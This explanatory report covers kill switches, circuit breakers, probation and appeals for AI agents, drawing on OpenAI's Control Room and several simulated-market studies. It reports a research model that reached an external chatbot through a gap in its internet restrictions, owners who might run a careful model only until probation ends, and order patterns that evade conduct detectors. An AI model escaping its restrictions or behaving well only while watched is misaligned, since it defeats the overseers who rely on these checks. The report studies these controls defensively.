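According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identifier. Before producing output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised. Once someone stops the job, Control Room denies its requests.

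Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because that software has fewer and more uniform paths to control. Research programs are a poor place for critical protections because they are decentralised and change often.

The 35-second delay occurs because the software caches (stores) recent authorisations so that it doesn't have to request a new one every time. A cached authorisation works much like a short lease. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

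If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This prevents jobs from running without supervision, but an outage also stops every job that depends on it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this rule already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to other models within days.

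Stopping a model's output doesn't stop the processes it has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program can continue running without new output. In a market, a script the agent wrote earlier might still send payments, so the operator also has to withdraw the agent's keys. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not released independent results on the system's performance.

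### How much an agent can do before it stops

The 35 seconds exclude the time to detect a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitor detected that a research model had reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

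A deadline can settle whether to pause an activity when nobody is sure the alarm is real. OpenAI expects its teams to pause a flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The table shows how many actions agents could take during each delay.

| Delay | One agent, 10 tasks an hour | 100 agents, one action a second each |
|---|---|---|
| Lease in Metere's test, 7.9 seconds | 0.02 | 790 |
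| Control Room's maximum, 35 seconds | 0.1 | 3,500 |
| OpenAI's deadline for ruling out a false alarm, 30 minutes | 5 | 180,000 |
| September shutdown, 2.5 hours | 25 | 900,000 |

In the invented market, replacing a 35-second switch with an instant one would prevent very little harm. Deciding sooner to stop a drifted agent would prevent much more, because the agent would do about ten harmful tasks in two and a half hours. In a market where agents act every second, even 35 seconds may be too long, and the operator needs gates or spending caps to limit losses until the stop takes effect.

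### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether an agent ordered to stop loses access to all systems and ceases all activity. Homeland Security Newswire recommends that agents pass a drill before they get any access, and that drills include agents working as a team. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that a group can do things that tests of single agents miss.

On the bookkeeping platform, the operator could run a drill using a test agent with a sub-agent, a scheduled payment and a spare copy of its key. The operator would trip the breaker without warning, then check the bank's records for the last payment that went through. The drill should include the people who handle alerts, since their uncertainty may cause more delay than the software does.

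Metere's tests, which were similar to a drill, show why realistic conditions matter. He wrote down the expected result of each attack beforehand and checked the outcome against separate records. Running real agents exposed six faults that scripted jobs had missed, and using the real security device exposed twelve more. In one of the twelve, 16 agents tried to use the device at once and all of them stopped, even though nobody had tampered with the device.

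A proposed US law would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down high-risk AI systems, according to Daniel Popovski, a policy adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia. He warns that relying on a "big red button" can weaken accountability, and argues that preventing agents from going wrong matters more.

### Deciding whether an agent may return

A timed suspension reduces the harm from a drifted agent but doesn't end it. Suppose the suspension lasts an hour and the agent then continues unchanged. With a CUSUM limit of 7, the agent would work for about 40 minutes before tripping the breaker again. Over many cycles, it would average about 1.6 harmful tasks an hour, compared with four if nobody stopped it. Readmitting agents based on their recent harm would fail in the same way, because a suspended agent causes none.

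Letting an agent back in automatically makes sense when the control system caused the stop. Metere's supervisors restart an agent when its lease comes back, because a lapsed lease is not evidence of misconduct. But after a tampering alert, a person has to clear the device. A fault once let people clear the alert by plugging in a second device, so Metere tied the alert to the machine. A market operator could similarly tie a suspension to the agent's owner, who might otherwise register the same agent under a new name.

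Whoever decides when a stopped agent can return should not profit from a quick return. OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a long session and let the user continue if the alarm was false. That is reasonable when the user would bear most of the harm. But on the bookkeeping platform, the agent's owner earns money from every invoice while the shops bear the losses, so the platform should decide.

The platform should base the decision on its own records. In one of Metere's runs, ten of 16 agents reported a result, but only five of those results were within 1% of the figure in the agent's own log. The wrong reports were in the expected format, and only an independent calculation exposed them. Before readmitting the invoice agent, the platform should find the cause of the drift, then check that the repaired version refuses the forged invoices the agent paid on Monday and those in the original admission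 test.

The operator can also restore some permissions before others. According to The Insider, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet. Similarly, the invoice agent could restart with known suppliers only.

### How long probation should last

Probation is the half-open state of an agent's breaker, and the operator has to decide how many low-risk tasks it should include. An agent that causes harm in a fraction *p* of its tasks has a probability of

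(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

of completing *n* tasks without causing any. If an operator requires a clean record and wants an agent with harm rate *p* to have at most a 5% chance of passing, these are the numbers needed:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 10 tasks an hour | Chance that a sound agent (1% harm) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 36 minutes | 94% |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 hours | 75% |
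| 5% | 59 | 5.9 hours | 55% |
| 3% | 99 | 9.9 hours | 37% |

Requiring six clean tasks screens out most badly drifted agents, but requiring enough clean tasks to rule out a 3% harm rate would reject nearly two-thirds of sound agents. Allowing a few mistakes works better. If the operator sets ten tasks and allows one to be harmful, a sound agent passes 99.6% of the time and an agent with a 40% harm rate still passes less than 5% of the time.

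Telling a 1% rate of harmful tasks from a 3% rate takes much longer. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the operator needs about 520 tasks, or 52 hours of nonstop work, and can allow up to nine harmful ones. A short probation can therefore rule out severe drift, but the ordinary monitor has to catch smaller drift.

The operator can make that monitor more sensitive at first by starting the agent's CUSUM score at 3.5 instead of zero. With a limit of 7, one harmful task immediately after probation would then trip the breaker. Seven acceptable tasks in a row would lower the score to zero.

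If complaints take a week to arrive, ten tasks without a complaint prove little. The platform can avoid the wait by mixing in old invoices, some of them forged, for which it already knows the right action. It can also cap real payments at $50 each, so an agent that got four of ten wrong would lose at most $200.

Probation has the same weakness as admission, because an owner may run a careful model only until probation ends. Raising the payment limit in small steps and continuing to include test invoices would make this more expensive.

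### When late information makes controls swing

An operator who adjusts restrictions using old information can tighten them too far, then loosen them too far. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) reports this kind of swing in a 5G network with a simulated radio link. One agent reserved more capacity for a group of users to protect them from delays. Another reduced total capacity to save energy when some of it was unused. The energy agent counted the reserve as unused and cut the total, which increased delays and led the other agent to reserve more.

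Neither agent caused these swings when it ran alone. When both ran, total capacity shifted again during a second burst of traffic in three of five runs.

Old information makes the problem worse because an agent keeps adjusting before it can see the effects of its earlier changes. If the two agents react strongly enough to each other, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang calculate that the swing will be at least

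δ · ⌈τ / *T*⌉

where δ is the size of each adjustment, τ the delay before its effect becomes visible, and *T* the time between adjustments. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a platform responds to fraud by lowering its limit on the number of payments by 100 every hour, but its fraud reports are three hours old. By the time it sees the effect of the first cut, it has lowered the limit by 300, even if 100 was enough. It may then raise the limit too far for the same reason.

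Hashemi Natanzi and Tang solved the problem with a small program that checked each proposed change. It rejected changes that broke fixed limits or were too small to matter, and after each change it required a wait longer than the delay in the information. The swings shrank from 8.4 to 0.4 blocks of radio capacity, out of 51. Their measure of how badly other users were starved of capacity fell from 40–55% to 0.3%. The protected users' delays did not improve.

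The agents in this experiment followed simple rules, so the experiment is good evidence that the interaction itself caused the swings. It is weaker evidence about language-model agents, which might learn to anticipate each other's changes or react less predictably. The researchers also only sketch their proof.

A market operator can use the same waiting rule for routine changes to fees and throttles but should exempt emergency stops. It should also spread out readmissions. If complaints take a day to arrive, 20 agents readmitted together while still badly drifted will do 1,920 harmful tasks before the first complaint, compared with 96 for a single agent.

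### Appeals and compensation

An owner who believes a trip was false needs a quick way to challenge it. A person who did not order the suspension should hear the appeal. The owner should be able to see which actions counted against the agent, so they can point out, for example, that all five strange accounts belonged to real suppliers. The platform can show these actions without revealing the exact limit. The results of appeals would also help the platform estimate its false-trip rate. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how many false alerts led to interventions through Control Room.

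Compensation for false trips can be cheap if reviews are quick. With the lower CUSUM limit and one-hour reviews, the invented market loses at most 200 tasks a week to false trips. At $10 a task, full compensation would cost up to $2,000 a week, or about 1.2 cents for each task the market handles. Stopping one drifted agent prevents losses of up to $67,200 a week, at $100 per harmful task.

If reviews took two days, compensation could reach $96,000 a week, more than the breaker saved. A platform that has to pay this compensation has a good reason to hire more reviewers or raise the limit. Freezing an agent instead of killing it also makes a mistaken stop less harmful, because the agent can resume where it left off, as all 16 did in Metere's test.

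Owners might try to provoke false trips to collect compensation. The platform can discourage this by paying no more than the agent normally earns after costs, and nothing for tasks that were still waiting when the agent returned.

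## Testing a breaker in a simulated market

Researchers can run the same week twice in a simulated market, once with a breaker and once without. If everything else stays the same, any difference in harm or completed work comes from the breaker or from chance. Nobody can rerun March 2020 without the exchange halts, so economists still disagree about what the halts did.

### What a fair test includes

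Suppose the bookkeeping platform wants to try its breaker on 100 simulated agents. A fair test would go like this:

1. Generate every invoice, forgery and quiet hour before the run starts, and use the same list with and without the breaker.
2. Start the drift at a known moment, for example by giving five agents a careless model at task 5,000. The platform can then count the tasks between the change and each trip. In an extra run without drift, every trip is false.
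3. Measure harm from records that the breaker does not use. The simulator knows which invoices are forged, so it can count forged invoices paid, while the breaker counts only unfamiliar accounts.
4. Report harm and acceptable work over the same period, and make that period longer than any restriction lasts.
5. Run simpler controls on the same list, such as a gate, a spending cap and random suspensions.
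6. Choose the breaker's limit on one set of runs and test it on another.

Suspending agents at random shows how much harm falls just from having fewer agents at work. In the invented market without spare capacity, the breaker removed 5.9 agents on average and cut harmful tasks from 29.5 an hour to 13.3. Removing 5.9 agents at random would reduce completed work by the same amount, but harmful tasks would fall only to about 27.8 an hour. The breaker's signal therefore accounts for the remaining drop of 14.5 harmful tasks an hour.

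Using the same events in both runs removes much of the luck that can hide a real effect. In one test in *TradeGauntlet*, a scripted trader with no restrictions traded between 34 and 90 lots (units of trade) in each of ten simulated sessions. One set of controls reduced its average by about 9 lots. If the controls had been tested on ten different sessions, a few lucky ones could easily have hidden that loss.

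Some random variation remains between the two runs because a language model may answer differently the second time. The runs also diverge once a breaker has stopped an agent, since other agents react to its absence. Operators therefore need many market histories. They should count each history as one observation, even if several sessions use it, because the same chance events affect all of those sessions.

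None of the studies below meets all six conditions. BazaarBench came closest to testing drift after admission, but it had no breaker. *The Irreversibility Budget* compared breakers with simpler controls, but it tested them in a burst of legitimate orders and without drift.

### Two Claude models on a simulated exchange

*TradeGauntlet* places one trading account on a simulated exchange and varies the controls around it. It generates each simulated market's outside events before trading starts, so every control is tested against the same events. A language model controlled the account in 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The language-model study cost $18.60 in total at list prices.

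Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the current orders in the market, its own open orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, then decided what to do. In half the sessions, its task was to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. In some sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

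The study tested two gates:

- The per-order gate rejects an order that is more than twice the usual quantity at the best price. It also rejects one that would place the account's orders at a third price level on the same side of the market, or that would trade with the account's own orders.
- The aggregate gate makes the same checks and also caps the total quantity of the account's waiting orders on each side.

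Separate rules check the record afterwards for four suspicious patterns and raise an alert if they find one. Neither model set off an alert while buying, but both did as market makers. Every alert was for a self-trade, in which the model's new order matched one of its own earlier orders. The table gives the market-making results. "Two-sided fills" means the smaller of the number of lots bought and the number sold.

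| Model and instructions | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
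| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session, about 15%, or roughly 16 lots for each alert session avoided across the 60 gated sessions. Most of this loss probably had nothing to do with self-trading. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on price levels, which Sonnet reached by quoting at several prices, and only 16 came from the ban on self-trades. A gate that blocked only self-trades would have prevented the same alerts and might have reduced fills much less, but the researchers did not test one.

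The reminder, the simplest control, reduced Sonnet's alerts without a clear loss of trade. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its trade by 2.8 lots per session with no measurable benefit. The reminder also seems to have made Haiku more likely to give replies that the software could not read. In market making, 45 of 360 sessions with the reminder contained such a reply, compared with 4 of 360 without it. The averages leave those sessions out, so they may understate the loss of trade.

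In the buying task, the aggregate cap made Haiku complete five percentage points less of the order and had no benefit, because there were no alerts to prevent. An operator would therefore have to test a control on each model and each kind of work. These tests also do not measure drift, because neither model changed during a session.

### Why zero alerts is partly built in

The gates reject any order that would trade with the account's own orders. Such self-trades caused all the alerts in the study, so with a gate on, the alert count had to be zero however the model behaved. Sonnet still attempted self-trades under the gate. The zero count shows that the gate works as designed, but not that Sonnet traded more carefully.

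The same point can be proved for the cap on waiting orders. Let *d* be the market's usual quantity at the best price, measured when an order arrives. The gate admits the order only if the account's total on that side stays within *m* times *d*. The matching alert requires a group of orders to total at least *k* times the largest *d* recorded for that group. After admission, an order can only shrink, through trades or cancellations. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the group can therefore never reach the alert level. In the study, *m* was 2 and *k* was 3. A scripted series of orders set off this alert in all 40 simulated markets without the cap, and in none with it.

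A circuit breaker can get a perfect score in the same way. Suppose the bookkeeping platform suspends an agent once it has paid five unfamiliar accounts, but defines harm in its test as paying ten. No agent would reach ten, so the test would show no harm even if fraudsters had switched to inflating payments to familiar suppliers. Counting forged or inflated invoices instead would avoid this problem.

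An automated search also found order patterns that gained from moving prices without triggering any conduct rule, so a lack of alerts does not prove good conduct. The researchers then trained a detector on similar patterns, and it flagged every session that used the patterns from the search. Part of that success comes from training on similar patterns, so the detector might do worse on a different kind of misconduct.

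### Who bears the false alarms

The trained detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker, which often cancels and replaces its orders. It flagged none of the 400 sessions by four other legitimate traders. Across all 500 sessions, the false-alarm rate was 3%, below the 5% the researchers allowed when they set the threshold. But if each flag suspended the account, the large market maker would lose about one session in seven. Adding two simpler detectors raised the number of the market maker's sessions flagged to 23 without catching any more of the evasive patterns.

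A test can easily miss this problem if it uses the wrong honest agents. *TradeGauntlet* includes an honest trader that only buys. This trader can never set off rules that require activity on both sides of the market, so its clean record is weak evidence that those rules are accurate.

Small differences in how honest agents behave can also affect whether they trigger false alerts. A legitimate market maker triggered an alert in 39 of 40 sessions when it replaced its orders every 170 seconds, but in none when it replaced them every 190 seconds, because the alert rule covered only orders cancelled within 180 seconds. A fair test on the bookkeeping platform would therefore need honest agents that often pay new suppliers, such as one working for a shop that has just opened.

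The researchers also caution that they chose the 180-second window after looking at the cases they used to judge it. Widening it from 120 seconds raised detections from 10 of 15 to all 15, which shows only that the rule fitted those cases. New cases would give a better estimate of the detection rate.

### An hour under a throttle

In *TradeGauntlet*, the control most like a circuit breaker is a throttle that can work alongside either gate. It rejects every new order if the account has had at least 20 accepted orders in the previous 30 minutes and its cancellations in that time exceed 90% of that number. Trading can resume once enough of the activity is more than 30 minutes old.

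The test ran the breaker on the scripted large market maker, which cancels orders as a normal part of its work, so every trip against it was false. The table gives average lots traded over ten sessions.

| Session length | No gate | Per-order gate with throttle | Aggregate gate with throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 60.5 | 26.4 | 51.8 |
| 60 minutes | 300.6 | 51.2 | 74.4 |

Over an hour, the per-order gate and throttle reduced volume by 83%. In all ten sessions, the market maker placed orders again after its first lockout, but it had not changed how it worked, so it was soon locked out again. A 12-minute test cannot show this cycle because it ends before the 30-minute window passes. Without restrictions, the market maker traded about five times as much in an hour as in 12 minutes, but under the per-order gate it traded only about twice as much.

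The aggregate gate allowed more trading even though it was stricter. The throttle counts only accepted orders, and the aggregate cap rejects some, so the market maker took longer to reach the limit of 20. Testing controls one at a time can therefore miss how they interact. In a separate test over 40 markets, switching off only the throttle raised the market maker's average volume under the aggregate gate from 50.9 lots to 59.1. It traded 59.5 lots with no gate, so the throttle caused most of the lost volume.

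A drop in volume can also overstate the cost to a trader. Under the aggregate cap, a more patient market maker lost 31% of its volume with no detectable change in profit. But other traders had fewer offers to trade against, so the lost volume may still matter for the market as a whole.

### SWARM's breaker among other levers

Aiersilan and Savitt tested a circuit breaker in their SWARM simulation alongside other controls, including a transaction tax, random audits, and a rule that makes reputations fade. The breaker freezes an agent for a set period when the agent's running toxicity, the average estimated probability that its interactions are harmful, exceeds a limit. It can also freeze an agent for accumulating too many violations. Most agents follow fixed scripts for types such as honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial.

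The paper's main comparison is between a market without controls and one under strict governance. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, but welfare, the agents' combined payoff, was 40% lower under strict governance (109 versus 181). However, the markets also had different agents and different payoffs for good and bad interactions. The market without controls had five agents, none of them adversarial, while the strict one had seven, including an adversarial agent and an extra opportunistic one. Because the strict market had worse agents, the equal toxicity might even mean that the controls worked, but this comparison isn't enough to tell.

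A better comparison comes from changing only the breaker's limit in the strict market. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Toxicity limit | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

Lowering the limit from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. The drop in toxicity is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is probably not due to chance. At 0.20, both measures were worse than at 0.35, probably because the limit was below the toxicity of normal conduct. Honest agents averaged about 0.26 in the paper's test of its scoring weights, so a limit of 0.20 would freeze them for ordinary work.

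These experiments compare stricter breakers with looser ones. They do not isolate the breaker's effect, because the tax, audits and other levers stayed on throughout and no run had the breaker off. The results at 0.65 and 0.80 are identical, but the breaker may still have frozen the adversarial agent at both limits, so neither row shows the market without a breaker.

Aiersilan and Savitt also don't report throughput for the breaker test. They give the number of interactions only for whole scenarios, and found fewer under strict governance. Welfare is a poor substitute because it depends on payoffs as well as activity. A tax, for example, reduces each agent's payoff even if the same trades take place.

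In one scenario, four honest agents shared a market with four adversarial ones, under a breaker and other controls. After an early period of exploitation, all interaction stopped and never resumed. Average toxicity was 0.308, close to the average without controls, because it covers only interactions that took place. An operator who tracked toxicity but not the volume of interactions would not have noticed that the market had stopped.

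The scripted agents also make it hard to compare the breaker with other interventions. A breaker can remove a scripted agent from the market, but the agent cannot respond to a price by behaving better. Raising the tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly. Making agents bear the full cost of their harm cut welfare from 262 to −68 and left toxicity unchanged. In a companion simulation where the rule for accepting interactions adapted, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare was higher when agents bore the full cost. Real agents, or their owners, might also respond to prices.

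### SYLVA's untested fallback

*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) describes a breaker that sends work back to a slower method instead of stopping it. SYLVA is a protocol for markets in which several agents complete a job together. In its test task, one agent converts an invoice's currency, another calculates the tariff, a third sets aside a reserve for risk, and a fourth prepares the payment. Once the same four agents have succeeded often enough on one category of invoice, the system combines their instructions into a shortcut that needs only one call to a language model.

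A change in tariff rules could suddenly make such a shortcut wrong, so the breaker tracks the shortcut's recent success rate and disables the shortcut if that rate drops below 80% over at least five calls. Invoices then go through the four separate agents again until a reliable team emerges under the new rules.

In a test with a live language model, the four-step method used about 2,766 tokens per task, compared with 601 in the market with shortcuts. Tripping the breaker would therefore more than quadruple token use for each task in that category, but work could continue. This type of breaker could limit disruption in markets where a slower, safer method exists.

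A rough calculation suggests that false trips would not add much overhead either. Suppose the window covers exactly five calls, so two failures within it trip the breaker, and a sound shortcut succeeds 96% of the time. The breaker would then trip falsely about once every 190 calls. In the live test, rebuilding a shortcut required at least eight successful runs of the full method, which would use about 17,000 extra tokens. Over 190 calls, the shortcut would have saved about 410,000 tokens. If a rule change made every result wrong, the breaker would trip after two calls.

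Zhao did not measure any of this and tested the shortcuts only under stable rules. With the live model, the market completed 96.1% of tasks with shortcuts and 94.4% without them. In a separate test of the router, without the shortcut breaker, Zhao changed the rules in half of the categories partway through. A router that gave less weight to old results and regularly tried new agents returned to 80% completion after 280 tasks in a simulation and 80 with the live model. A ranking that never discounted old results did not recover in either.

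Automated software tests confirmed that the contract disables a failing shortcut, but they don't show that this reduces harm. To isolate the breaker's effect, Zhao would have to change the rules while shortcuts were in use and compare runs with the breaker on and off.

### Preventing a bad trade instead of suspending the trader

Ng and Shen (2026) compared a rule much like a breaker with several other remedies in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Their market began with 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to barter. After agreeing to a trade, an agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers also added agents scripted to cheat at known times, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

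Under the breaker-like rule, which the study calls governance, an automatic monitor checked for four signs of trouble, such as cheating in more than 40% of recent trades. Repeated offences led to a warning, then fines, then a three-round suspension. Under mediation, two agents could hand their trade to a neutral program that exchanged the goods for them, so neither could cheat. The table shows the average benefit to each honest agent, measured as points for goods consumed minus production costs.

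| Rounds | Scripted cheats | No mechanism | Governance | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 318 | 318 | 359 |
| 51–100 | 4 of 22 agents | 310 | 316 | 388 |
| 101–150 | 8 of 26 | 298 | 336 | 402 |
| 151–200 | 16 of 34 | 283 | 319 | 407 |
| Total | | 1,209 | 1,288 | 1,556 |

Governance neither helped nor hurt before the cheats arrived, then helped somewhat as they multiplied. An operator would want this pattern from a breaker, but the overall gain was only 7% and each column comes from a single run. In a later run where the cheats had a simple adversarial prompt, honest agents' total rose by 14%, and the researchers think the extra trading helped. The prompt would be expected to lower that total, so a rise this large makes it hard to be confident in a 7% gain.

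One of the governance signals fired when an agent completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, so it could also penalize an honest agent whose neighbours all cheat.

Mediation did much better, with a total 29% above the market without a mechanism, but the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 8,330. If the 12,563 trades include some in which one side delivered nothing, part of the drop was prevented harm. Otherwise, honest agents may have earned more from fewer or better trades. Measured by trade count alone, mediation cut throughput by a third, even though honest agents consumed more of what they needed or spent less producing it.

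The researchers then spent six rounds of prompt-writing trying to break mediation. The best attack combined misleading messages with trade offers that the attackers never meant to honour. It reduced honest agents' total by 13.3%, to 1,350. That was still higher than their total with no mechanism against cheats that only followed a script. The researchers did not attack governance this way, so its resistance to such attacks is unknown.

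Mediation works because the program can check that both sides have supplied the promised goods before it exchanges them. A bookkeeping platform could use mediation to hold a payment until a delivery arrives. It would be less useful for work whose quality takes weeks to judge. The study did not test drift, since the scripted cheats were new arrivals that cheated from the start. A good admission check might have kept them out.

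### Careful firms and sceptical buyers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested remedies that work through the agents' instructions. In one market, five firms run by language models sold the same product for a simulated year. Buyers compared a few firms and chose the cheapest, and firms often undercut each other until they were selling below cost. The researchers replaced some of the firms with "Stabilizing Firms", which were instructed to keep prices above cost and which also reviewed their own best past decisions.

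When each buyer compared three firms and there were no Stabilizing Firms, 87% of firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% on GPT 5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With three Stabilizing Firms, the rates for Gemini and GPT were both above 80%. When all five firms were Stabilizing Firms, Gemini's rate fell to 7%. When buyers compared all five firms, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt on every model, even when all five were Stabilizing Firms.

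A firm that keeps its price up while others undercut it may sell nothing. Each firm started with $500 and paid $2 a day in fixed costs, so a firm with no sales would run out of money within about 250 days. This means careful agents can fail before careless ones. An outside rule that applied to every firm, such as a minimum price, would not put careful agents at a disadvantage, but it could keep prices too high.

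The other market had twelve used-car sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest seller controlled several of the seller accounts and described poor cars as good ones. "Skeptical Guardian" buyers had instructions to compare the price with the claimed quality and to check whether the seller's reputation matched the description. With six dishonest accounts and buyers running on Gemini, these instructions reduced fraud's share of revenue by roughly 30% and nearly eliminated buyers' losses, while trading volume stayed about the same.

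Among these studies, this is the clearest case of reducing harm without reducing trade, but the result rests on three runs per setting. An owner could also remove the instructions after the agent is admitted, so an operator relying on such checks would have to run them outside the agent.

### Results side by side

Most of these studies tested gates, instructions or mediation, so few of the results below measure a circuit breaker directly.

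| Study and control | Harm measure | Throughput measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TradeGauntlet*, aggregate gate on Sonnet | Sessions with a conduct alert | Two-sided fills | Alerts fell from 12 of 60 sessions to none; fills fell by about 15% | The gate blocks the only event that caused alerts |
| *TradeGauntlet*, per-order gate with throttle | None, since the trader was legitimate | Lots traded in an hour | Volume fell from 301 to 51 | One scripted trader and ten sessions |
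| Aiersilan and Savitt, breaker limit of 0.35 instead of 0.65 | Toxicity | None for this test; welfare only | Toxicity fell by 8% and welfare by 26% | No run without the breaker |
| Zhao, 80% drift breaker | None for the breaker | None for the breaker | Software tests passed | No test during a rule change |
| Ng and Shen, governance | Honest agents' benefit, indirectly | Number of trades | Benefit rose by 7% | One run |
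| Ng and Shen, mediation | Honest agents' benefit, indirectly | Number of trades | Benefit rose by 29%; trades fell by 34% | One run, and unclear whether the lost trades were useful |
| Karten and colleagues, Stabilizing Firms on Gemini, buyers comparing three firms | Bankruptcies | Sales volume | Bankruptcies fell from 87% to 7% with all five firms | Failed when buyers compared all five firms |
| Karten and colleagues, Skeptical Guardian | Fraud's share of revenue | Bids per time step | Fraud's share fell by about 30% at similar volume | Three runs, and owners can remove the instructions |
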